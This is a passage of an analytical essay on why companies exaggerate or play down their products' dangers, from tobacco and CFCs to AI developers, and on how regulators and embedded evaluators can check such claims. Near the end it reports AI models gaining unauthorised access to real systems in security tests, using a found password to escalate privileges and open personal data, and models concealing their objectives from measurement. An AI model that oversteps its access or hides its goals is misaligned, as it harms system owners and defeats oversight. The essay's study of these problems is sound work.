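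The ways companies may benefit from the claim are much older. Critics accused Altria of using a warning about nicotine to keep smokers from leaving cigarettes. Monsanto's executives sought regulation before they had any engineered food to sell. As a recent example of changing the subject, Kayser-Bril says that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport capsule that existed only on paper, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

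Technology companies still use the tobacco industry's method of disputing the evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube, accused in court of designing addictive products, argued that the evidence against the companies was too weak. OpenAI likewise denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. The companies speak more freely about a future catastrophe, for which nobody can yet sue them, than about harms that have already led to lawsuits.

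## What predicts whether a company overstates or understates

Like the AI companies, earlier sellers were more open about some dangers than others, often for commercial reasons. They mostly overstated a danger when the warning would lose them few customers, and mostly asked for regulation when it would cost their rivals more than themselves. A company can ask for regulation without overstating the danger. The Chicago meat packers, for example, asked for government inspectors while insisting that their meat was clean.

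### A drug maker that warned against its own tablets

The best-documented case of a company exaggerating the danger of its own product involves Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. According to the FTC, its maker, Indivior, expected competition from cheaper generic tablets once its exclusive rights expired in 2009. Before they arrived, Indivior developed a film that dissolves in the mouth.

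Indivior, then part of Reckitt Benckiser, promoted Suboxone film as less likely than the tablets to harm children by accident, a claim the Justice Department called false and misleading. In September 2012, the company told the FDA that it had discontinued the tablets over safety concerns. The Justice Department alleged that executives knew the main reason was to delay generic competitors. The FDA rejected the company's petition in February 2013 and approved generic tablets the same day, but most patients had already switched to the film. Reckitt Benckiser later settled the federal cases for $1.4 billion. FDAnews' *Indivior Pays $600 Million to Settle DOJ Probe Into Suboxone* (2020) reports that Indivior pleaded guilty to making false statements about the product's safety for children.

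Purdue Pharma made a similar claim about its painkiller OxyContin after replacing the original tablets with a version that was harder to inject or snort. The FDA (2013) agreed that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons, and refused to approve generic copies of it. But when Endo made the same argument about its painkiller Opana ER, the FDA rejected it. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, noted that OxyContin's patent expired on the day of the FDA's ruling, whereas Opana already had generic competitors that the agency would have had to remove. All three companies had a commercial reason to call their old product unsafe, so a regulator can't judge from motive alone which of them was right.

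### The cases side by side

The table scores the main cases on seven conditions that might influence what a company says about its product's dangers. A protected replacement is a newer product that competitors cannot easily copy.

| Case | Danger claim | Rule would hurt rivals more | Protected replacement | Warning loses customers | Lawsuits over past harm | Harm | Danger suggests power | Rule looked inevitable |
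|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl, 1925 | Understated | No | No | Yes | Some risk | Present in workers, slow in the public | No | No |
| Cigarette makers, 1954–98 | Understated | Advertising limits only | No | Yes | High risk | Present | No | No |
| Philip Morris, 2000–09 | Mildly understated | Yes | No | Few | High risk, but candour helped | Present | No | Yes |
| Altria and Reynolds on e-cigarettes, 2014 | Overstated compared with cigarettes | Yes | No | Few | Low risk | Uncertain | No | Yes |
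| DuPont on CFCs, 1974–85 | Understated | No | No | Yes | Low risk | Future | No | At times |
| DuPont on CFCs, 1986–88 | Roughly accurate | Yes | Yes | Mostly to its own substitutes | Low risk | Future, then measured | No | Yes |
| Syngenta on metolachlor, 2002 | Slightly overstated | Yes | Yes | To its own substitute | Low risk | Hard to trace | No | No |
| Indivior on Suboxone tablets, 2012 | Overstated | Yes | Yes | To its own film | Low risk | Present | No | No |
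| Chicago packers, 1884–1906 | Understated | Yes | No | Yes | Low risk | Present | No | By 1906 |
| Monsanto, 1986 | None made | Disputed | No | Feared | None | Future | No | No |
| Florists and interior designers | Overstated | Yes | No | No | None | Present but slight | Suggests skill | Already in force |
| AI companies on catastrophe, 2023–26 | Disputed | Some rules | No | Few | None yet | Future | Yes | Increasingly |
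| AI companies on harm to users, 2025–26 | Understated, according to lawsuits | No | No | Yes | Growing risk | Present | No | Partly |

Thirteen cases are too few to test seven factors, since several different explanations would fit them equally well. The cases are also famous, mostly because a lawsuit or an investigation opened a company's files. Companies that considered a warning and decided against it left nothing to score. Hindsight also makes some cases easier to score, because we know what lead and cigarettes did to people but don't yet know what AI will do.

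Studies that start from every company with an opportunity to overstate or understate a danger, instead of from the scandals, avoid some of these problems. Fewer than one in twenty of the drug cases Perlman examined fitted her theory. Winslett (2024), in *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk*, admires her work but objects that it does not deal directly with rival explanations, so readers cannot tell how much company strategy explains any particular rule.

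### Customers and rivals

In these cases, the best predictor is whether the company expected to lose customers by admitting a danger. Ethyl, the cigarette makers, DuPont before 1986 and the packers all risked losing sales this way, and all understated the danger. Florists lost no customers by telling a judge about the danger of broken wires, and Syngenta and Indivior expected their customers to move to a newer product from the same company. Philip Morris is a partial exception. By 2000 it would have lost few smokers by being candid, yet it still described the danger mildly, which suggests that a company also needs a reason to exaggerate.

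Companies that overstate a danger often do so because regulation would hurt their rivals. Reynolds, Syngenta, Indivior and the interior designers all had competitors that a rule would shut out or hold back. But Philip Morris and the Chicago packers did too, and neither overstated the danger. A cost advantage over rivals therefore seems to predict which companies will ask for regulation better than it predicts which will exaggerate.

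Wider evidence suggests that rules move profit from one company to another. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas published *Predation through Regulation*, on how workplace-safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits in American manufacturing. They separated a rule's direct cost to a company from the advantage the company gains when the rule costs its competitors more. Competitors may pay more because they are too small to spread the cost, or because inspectors treat them more strictly. Bartel and Thomas found evidence that larger firms, and those in the older industrial states, gained at the expense of smaller firms and those in the Sun Belt.

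Small firms do not always lose from regulation, however. The Chicago economist Pashigian pointed out in the 1980s that small plants might benefit from environmental rules if inspectors visited them less often. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of each company's wage bill that went to tasks required by regulation. The share was highest at companies with about 500 employees, where it was 47 per cent greater than at the smallest companies and 18 per cent greater than at the largest. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms and uneven enforcement as likely reasons. The middle-sized companies, which on average bear the heaviest burden, are often the most likely to challenge a market leader.

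Kennard tested whether such differences affect lobbying in *The Enemy of My Enemy*. In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Alcoa, an aluminium maker that had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda relied on a utility that burned mostly coal, and threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

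Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded companies and counted a company as a supporter if it both lobbied on the bill and publicly backed it. To estimate competitors' costs, Kennard used the share of them in coal-dependent areas. A company was about 70 per cent more likely than the base rate to support the bill when this share was one standard deviation above average. How much the company's own area depended on coal made little difference. This is a correlation, and a company's address is only a rough guide to its costs, but the result suggests companies care about how a rule affects them compared with their rivals.

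Kennard's mathematical model shows how large the difference has to be. If two companies sell the same product and each decides how much to make, a company's profit is

(A + rival's unit cost − 2 × own unit cost)² ÷ 9

where A is the price at which nobody would buy. With A at $100 and no other costs, each company earns about $1,111. A rule that adds $2 to one company's unit cost and $10 to its rival's raises the first company's profit by 12 per cent, to about $1,248. If the rule instead adds $6 to the first company's cost, its profit falls by 4 per cent even though its rival still pays more. The company gains only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit, so at most one of the two can gain.

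### Replacements, lawsuits and inevitable rules

DuPont, Syngenta and Indivior all turned against an old product when they had a protected replacement, or expected to have one soon. Perlman found the same behaviour across the pesticide industry. The harm can fall on people in other countries. In 2007 Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that richer countries' limits on pesticide residues harmed farmers in developing countries, who could not afford the newer chemicals. Florists and interior designers, however, overstated the dangers of their own work without having a replacement to sell. DuPont's claims about CFCs from 1986 stayed within the evidence even though it had a replacement on the way.

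Fear of lawsuits encourages companies to stay silent about past injuries and to warn more fully about future ones. It helped keep cigarette makers quiet about addiction and probably prompted Altria's long e-cigarette warning. It does little to explain DuPont's denials in the 1970s, since a person with skin cancer could hardly trace the disease to a particular company's refrigerant.

When a product's harm is distant or uncertain, a company has more room to distort the evidence, and whether it overstates or understates the danger depends on its other interests. Ethyl and DuPont used the uncertainty to argue that nobody had proved leaded gasoline harmful. AI companies can warn of a future disaster that nobody can disprove.

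AI is the only industry in the table whose warnings might make the product itself look more powerful. Interior designers' warnings made their training look more valuable, a weaker version of the same effect. But the nuclear industry, as Kayser-Bril observed, played its dangers down. One clear example and one counterexample are only weak evidence that this factor matters.

Companies often begin to support regulation once they think it is coming. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argues that a company's strategy depends on whether a rule would help or hurt it, and on how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A company that expects to lose will oppose the rule when pressure is low and hedge, by backing a milder version, when pressure is high. DuPont hedged in this way before the dispute over CFCs reached its height. In 1976 its chairman, Irving Shapiro, told a senior colleague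 to work with Congress on a law about testing new chemicals, and later called the result "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont supported broad environmental laws while resisting rules aimed at its own products.

In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025) studied oil and gas companies' positions on American methane rules between 2014 and 2021 and found two further influences. Companies may want a rule that forces the worst performers to improve, because one careless company damages the whole industry's reputation. They also hesitate to speak up because supporting regulation, or opposing it too weakly, can bring a harsher rule than they wanted, which Drahos calls "precipitation risk". Monsanto does not fit the theory of inevitability, since its executives asked for rules while the Reagan administration was cutting regulation.

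### Rough numbers for three cases

DuPont easily met the condition for a profitable warning after 1986 because a limit on production could raise the industry's profits. The Los Angeles Times article *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported in August 1988 that the EPA expected forced cuts to let CFC makers earn an extra $7.2 billion through higher prices. DuPont had more than half of American capacity, so its share might have been about $3.6 billion. Subtracting the more than $500 million it had invested in substitutes by 1993 leaves roughly $3 billion, before counting anything the substitutes earned.

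This estimate is probably too high, because a windfall tax followed and customers quickly gave up CFCs. The EPA had wanted to take the extra profit through fees or by auctioning production rights, but Joe Steed of DuPont said at the time that the company did not expect a windfall.

Reynolds's 2014 request for a ban on open e-cigarettes also looks profitable. Americans spent about $2.5 billion on e-cigarettes that year, including about $1 billion on closed devices. If Reynolds had a quarter of closed-device sales, which is a guess, it had 10 per cent of the whole market. A ban would have left only closed devices and raised its share to 25 per cent. By the formula, Reynolds would have gained unless the market shrank by 60 per cent, which would have required every open-device user to give up e-cigarettes. If a third of the spending on open devices had moved to closed ones, Reynolds's sales would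 have risen from $250 million to $375 million.

The same kind of company can make opposite choices at different times, as cigarette makers did. One guess is that Marlboro's share would have slipped from 40 to 38 per cent without the 2009 tobacco law. In that case, supporting the law was worthwhile for Marlboro's maker as long as it shrank the cigarette market by less than 5 per cent, ignoring compliance costs. By then, candour about the dangers was worth the lost sales, but it was not in the 1950s, when the cancer scare had cut sales by about 9 per cent.

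### Understating one hazard while overstating another

A company can overstate one danger while understating another. Altria's treatment of the risks of e-cigarettes and Marlboro, and OpenAI's treatment of the risks of human extinction and harm to ChatGPT users, suggest that companies understate harm that has already happened and overstate harm that might happen later. Lawsuits explain much of this, because only customers who have already been injured can sue.

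DuPont and Indivior did the reverse. Once DuPont decided to give up CFCs, it stopped emphasising the scientific uncertainty and began to stress the risks of delay. At the same time, producers were slow to share what they knew about the replacement chemicals. Hembra (1989), in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, told Congress that the toxicity data were incomplete and that two of the seven American producers, whom Hembra did not name, had not supplied information the EPA requested. Indivior exaggerated the danger of its old tablets and made false claims about the safety of its new film.

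Whether a company expects to pay for the harm explains more of the cases than whether the harm is past or future. Companies understated hazards that would cost them damages or sales. They were more willing to stress the hazards of products they were abandoning, or hazards whose cost would fall on someone else.

By this reasoning, AI companies should keep quiet about catastrophe, since the danger comes from the models they plan to sell. A public warning could also help a future plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the harm. The companies give the warnings anyway, so either the warnings drive away few customers, perhaps because danger makes a model sound capable, or the companies' leaders believe what they say and accept the risk, or both are true.

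### What the factors predict for AI companies

Leading developers that keep control of their models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, would be expected to stress future catastrophes, understate harm to current users, and ask for rules they already largely meet. In 2026 they mostly did. Both warned of losing control of AI, and both had published safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI disputed its liability for harm to users, while Anthropic called the impact of its own models' unauthorised actions minimal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 but opposed prior approval in 2025, which also roughly matches the change in pressure for regulation, though no licensing rule looked inevitable even in 2023.

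A rule helps a leading company only if it protects the company's market share. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns 30 per cent of the profits from frontier AI and expects cheaper competitors to cut that to 25 per cent. If a rule prevented the decline, a warning could shrink total profits by nearly 17 per cent before the company was worse off, ignoring compliance costs. If Chinese developers ignored the rule and took the same customers anyway, any shrinkage would leave the company worse off. This suggests a commercial reason, besides his stated one, for Amodei to ask for tighter controls on chip exports alongside rules for American companies.

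Anthropic's proposed waiting period and its willingness to remain open to lawsuits even when it obeys an AI law fit these predictors badly. The export controls on its models in June 2026 are a good example of what Drahos calls precipitation risk. A company guided only by profit might have said less about the dangers afterwards, but Anthropic said more. Part of the reason may have been the shared reputation that Drahos describes, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Google does not fit either, because it also sells leading closed models and should score much like Anthropic, but it opposed California's SB 1047 and has said less about catastrophe.

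Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can download and run them. They cannot take a model back once people have copied it, so rules that allow dangerous models to be withdrawn threaten them more than a company that can switch off access. Open-weight developers are therefore likely to understate the danger and oppose such rules. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, opposed SB 1047, and its chief AI scientist ridiculed the fear of AI takeover. Mark Zuckerberg's signature on the White House Accord fits this pattern less well, though it required little of Meta.

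Chip makers have the strongest reason to understate AI's dangers, because every developer buys chips and anything that slows training cuts demand for them. Nvidia also has little market share left to gain from regulation. If, for illustration, it earned 80 per cent of the industry's profits, even a complete monopoly would make up for the market shrinking by only 20 per cent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes both a slowdown and export limits, so Nvidia fits the predictions better than any other AI company.

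The prediction for small firms depends on where a law sets its threshold. A start-up that the law exempts loses nothing if larger companies face inspections, and may gain some of their customers. A company slightly above the threshold would face the heaviest burden for its size, much like the firms with 500 employees in Trebbi and Zhang's data, and is likely to complain the most. Small companies that test other developers' models are likely to favour regulation, because it would bring them business. It is hard to tell from the public record of 2026 what small firms wanted, since investors such as Andreessen Horowitz voiced much of the opposition on their behalf.

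## How a regulator can correct for the bias

A company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, as DuPont was about CFCs, so the profit alone is not enough reason for a regulator to ignore the company's warnings.

Ignoring companies would also leave some regulators with almost no evidence. Wagner and Michaels (2004), in *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science*, point out that privately sponsored research is often the only evidence on whether a pesticide or an industrial chemical is safe. So the regulator has to work out how much weight to give a self-interested claim.

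### What a biased speaker can still convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker does not, can say anything without penalty, and wants a somewhat different decision from the one that would suit the decision-maker. The decision-maker cannot check the expert's statement, but knows the direction and size of the expert's bias.

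Suppose a company knows how dangerous a product is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the regulator thinks every value equally likely. The regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants one 10 points stricter because it would hurt rivals. If the regulator believed the exact number the company reported, the company would add 10 to the true value. Once the regulator learned to subtract 10, the company would add 20, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

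The company can still honestly say something vaguer, such as whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator can respond with the middle of that range, a strictness of 15 or 65. If the true danger is 20, the company would like a strictness of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it does best by telling the truth. If the danger is 50, it would like 60, which is closer to 65, so it again does best by telling the truth.

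When the company wants a rule b points stricter than the regulator does, the number of ranges it can credibly tell apart is the largest whole number n for which

2n(n − 1)b < 100

If the bias b is 5, the company can tell the regulator whether the danger is between 0 and 13, 13 and 47, or 47 and 100. The ranges are narrowest at the low end, so a company that wants strict rules gives more precise information when it says a danger is small. The regulator in this model should ignore the company only if b is 25 or more, because the company can then convey nothing.

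Real regulators seldom know b, but they can check the company's claims and penalize lying, both of which the model rules out.

### What one warning is worth

A regulator who cannot yet check a company's warning can estimate how much weight to give it. In an invented example, 20 of 100 products are seriously hazardous and the other 80 are harmless. A company that would gain from regulation warns about 90 per cent of the hazardous products and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. That makes 18 true warnings and 48 false ones, so a warning raises the chance that a product is seriously hazardous from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent (18 in 66).

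| | Company that gains from a rule | Company that loses from a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if the hazard is serious | 90% | 50% |
| Warns if it is not | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a serious hazard after a warning | 27% | 71% |
| Chance of a serious hazard after silence | 6% | 12% |

The company that loses from regulation warns about only 14 products, but 10 of them are dangerous. The important figure is the ratio between the first two rows, which is 10 for this company and 1.5 for the other.

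Even a rise from 20 to 27 per cent can change the right decision. If a rule would cost $120 million and would prevent $500 million of harm should the danger be real, its expected benefit is $100 million at the original odds and about $136 million after the warning. A regulator who dismissed the warning would wrongly reject the rule.

The regulator can learn much more from an outside test. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of serious hazards and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless products. Among the 66 products in the first company's warnings, it would flag about 14 dangerous ones and 5 safe ones, so a positive result raises the chance that a product is seriously hazardous from 27 to 75 per cent. A negative result lowers it to about 8 per cent. The warnings also help the regulator decide what to test. Testing only those 66 products would find about 14 of the 20 serious hazards,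 while testing all 100 would find 16.

A second warning from a rival with the same interest adds less than the first, because both companies may be speaking for the same reason. This limits how much warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI can corroborate each other. Nvidia would lose sales if AI development slowed, so a warning from its chief executive would be stronger evidence.

People who disagree about AI companies partly disagree about the 60 per cent figure. Someone who thinks the companies would give the same warnings about a harmless technology should set it at 90, in which case the warnings carry no information. Someone who puts weight on what the companies' leaders said before they had anything to sell should set it much lower.

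### Separating the danger from the rule

A company that warns of a danger and proposes a remedy makes two claims, and the regulator can accept one without the other. Reynolds was right in 2014 that some e-cigarette liquid lacked child-resistant packaging, but the problem called for a packaging rule, not the ban on open devices it wanted. In the monks' case, the Fifth Circuit rejected the danger claim itself because Louisiana's other burial laws contradicted it.

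After a disaster, legislators often adopt a remedy that someone has already prepared. The 1902 law on vaccines and serums covered only products sold across state lines, so it would not have covered the contaminated antitoxin that the St. Louis health department had made for its own city.

Judging the remedy separately also means asking who would pay for it. If a company proposes a rule that it already meets, the regulator can ask whether a rule that costs the company money would reduce the danger as well or better. The regulator may learn more from the company's reaction to that alternative than from its original warning.

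### Finding out what the company knows

DuPont's public statement on CFCs in September 1986 roughly matched what its scientists had calculated in June. By contrast, what Dow Corning published about its silicone breast implants did not match what it had found. Wagner and Michaels quote a court's account of a study in which the company put implants into four dogs. After six months the implants seemed to work properly, but after two years the tissue around them was inflamed, a sign of an immune reaction. When Dow Corning published the results several years later, it left out the bad findings and implied that the implants were safe.

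Comparing public and internal statements can expose exaggeration too, as in the Justice Department's case against Indivior over the Suboxone tablets.

A company that expects this comparison can keep few documents on file, as Brown & Williamson's lawyer advised. Wagner and Michaels cite an account that the company also shipped its research on smoking and cancer out of the country. Internal papers can also be inconclusive, as Syngenta's memos were.

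A regulator usually cannot see a company's internal papers unless it has the power to demand them. Lawsuits opened the files of Ethyl's partners and the cigarette makers, but only after decades of sales. A regulator that can demand papers earlier may still have to keep them secret. Under the American pesticide and chemical laws that Wagner and Michaels examined, a company could claim a trade secret by stamping "confidential" on a document. It did not have to give a reason, no company official had to take responsibility for the claim, and there was no penalty for a frivolous one. Congress has since required chemical makers to justify many of these claims.

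Companies can also use contracts to keep evidence from outsiders. A textile manufacturer invoked a confidentiality agreement to stop university researchers from publishing data on a lung disease among workers who handled nylon fibres. The researchers' university sided with the company and closed their unit.

### Testing, disclosure and penalties

Independent tests of filter cigarettes in 1957 pushed companies to cut tar. But a test's independence depends on its terms. For example, the Bureau of Mines let Ethyl approve the Bureau's manuscript on leaded petrol.

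Letting companies collect their own samples is worse. A 1969 law made American coal-mine operators sample the dust in their mines every two months, send the samples to a government laboratory, and pay a fine if the dust exceeded the limit. In the 1990s the laboratory found that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. The suspicious samples came from about a third of the mines under the law, and courts eventually convicted more than 200 operators and contractors. The laboratory was independent, but it could not correct for samples that the operators had chosen. AI companies pose a similar problem when they decide which version of a model an outsider may test.

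Disclosure of funding tells a reader which studies to treat with caution because of the funding effect, but not how much to discount their results. Wagner and Michaels argue that American law wrongly subjects publicly funded research to the closest scrutiny while private research largely escapes it. They describe how some sponsors have hidden their role by paying through nonprofit organisations, while others have published one study several times under different authors' names so that it looked like several. Their evidence concerns companies that under-report harm, but a company with a replacement to sell could use the same freedom to make its old product look worse.

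Penalties discourage companies from lying about danger, whether they understate or overstate it. The courts have punished cigarette makers for denying harm and Indivior for false safety claims. Penalties against overstatement are risky because a regulator may be wrong about the danger. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, even though they were telling the truth. A safer rule would punish only speakers who knew a claim was false or had no reasonable basis for it.

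### Rules that do not reward size

If a rule gave large companies no advantage over small ones, they would have less reason to exaggerate their products' dangers to get it passed. Congress nearly wrote such a rule in 1906, when it used taxes to pay meat inspectors, but the Department of Agriculture then refused to send inspectors to the smallest plants.

Fees can rise with a company's sales. The United States charges drug makers for reviewing their applications, but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Regulators funded by fees may become reluctant to offend the companies that pay them, which is an argument for combining fees with public money.

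A threshold can exempt small companies, as in California's AI law and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. The exemption protects competition, but it also covers a dangerous model from a company with little revenue. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on the model and pay small developers' testing costs. Computing power, the usual measure for models, is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same results with less of it.

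An expiry date forces a legislature to decide again whether a rule is worth keeping. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, whereas Louisiana's florists have had their licence since 1936. Florida failed to abolish the interior designers' licence because the licence's opponents needed a new law to end it. With an expiry date, the designers would have needed a new law to keep it, although the same people would presumably still have come to the hearing.

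### What the AI laws can check

California's SB 53, the disclosure law that Anthropic endorsed, took effect in January 2026. It also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger, and forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. As worded, this ban covers exaggeration as well as denial.

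The state has no body that tests the models, so it can more easily show that a company broke a promise than that it misjudged a danger. Developers may also remove trade secrets from what they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories must assess severe risks and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test their most powerful models. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can therefore compare a company's public claims with its internal ones, which California mostly can't. It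 has less power over a model that a company uses only in its own American laboratories. Companies send their detailed reports to the AI Office instead of publishing them, so outsiders have to rely on the Office's account of what they contain.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what models can do, including whether they can attack computer systems or help someone make a weapon. It depends largely on companies for access to unreleased models. It can test models with published weights without permission, and in 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones and were less secure. As a government body, the center has its own interests, in this case a commercial rivalry with China. Its small budget also limits how many warnings it can check.

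### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model is not enough and why outside evaluators need the employee-like access that Amodei proposed in September. Some dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and some depend on how well the company monitors its models. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face began earlier in development, so outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught it.

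Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. They could do the same with warnings. For example, an evaluator with access to a model could test the claim that it can find unknown flaws in bank software, but not the claim that AI may end humanity.

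Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments, and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

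Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, but OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may see, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research did secure the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will know what it could not examine.

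METR's first results under the new arrangement show the value of this access and its limits. Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which outsiders could hardly check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this claim using the company's internal evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where Anthropic had made cuts.

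That reason is plausible, and chemical companies give the same one for secrecy. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated, would probably force METR to withdraw. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. By contrast, bank supervisors, whom Amodei offered as a precedent, answer to the state.

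Other critics worry about the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members fear an AI catastrophe. An evaluator with such ties might be too gentle with friends at the company and too quick to confirm their fears, and both would favour a company that warns of danger. One remedy is to include evaluators who doubt the danger, as long as they have the skill to test it.

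### Who pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR is funded mainly by donations, and in past years it has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free use of their models. Other evaluators have commercial interests in the industry. Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services built on its models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire the same year, so a competitor of OpenAI partly owns one of its assessors. Apollo Research sells software for monitoring AI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

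An experiment in Gujarat, India, offers the best evidence that payment matters. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random selection of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

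AI companies could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their revenue, and a public body could assign the evaluators. In June, Anthropic suggested a system for assigning evaluators, but so far the companies have chosen their own. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because few teams have the skill and a second team would need the same access as the first.

### Anthropic's share-sale filing

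On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

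The State of AI, a little-known news site, had argued in September that Anthropic had risked little by talking of extinction for five years, and that the test would come when its officers and directors had to sign their names to it. Signing is only a partial test, because a company also risks little by putting a warning in a risk section. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus or a serious risk that it left out, but in practice they sue when something goes wrong and the share price falls. An investor who buys shares despite a warning, and then sees no disaster, has lost nothing.

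A careful lawyer would include a risk warning in a company's filing even if the danger were remote. Suppose a company in Anthropic's position would list a risk 95 per cent of the time when it is serious and 90 per cent of the time when it is not. A regulator who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the risk was serious would then raise that estimate to only about 21 per cent after reading the warning.

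ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's central sentence on extinction, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The sentence applies only to AI without appropriate safeguards and gives no probability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that Anthropic was playing the danger down to sound like a normal company. A lawyer might answer that nobody can substantiate a figure like Amodei's. Either way, Anthropic told investors less than Amodei has told the public, whereas a company using extinction to sell shares would do the reverse.

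The specific admissions in the filing are better evidence than the general warning. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The owners of those systems can contradict the account if it is wrong, and the admission could help them sue. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, but outsiders should check this before relying on it.

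Nolan also quotes Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. If this is true, evaluators who depend on the same methods will have the same difficulty.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

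On its own, this claim invites suspicion because it advertises the power of models that outsiders cannot use, based on evidence they cannot examine. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

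Whitehouse did not say who had made the discovery and directed that question to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two days later, the companies said that the American government's announcement of 2 December had referred to their findings. Whitehouse's agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how the agency had checked it. So the confirmation is less independent than a test by someone who had started from scratch.

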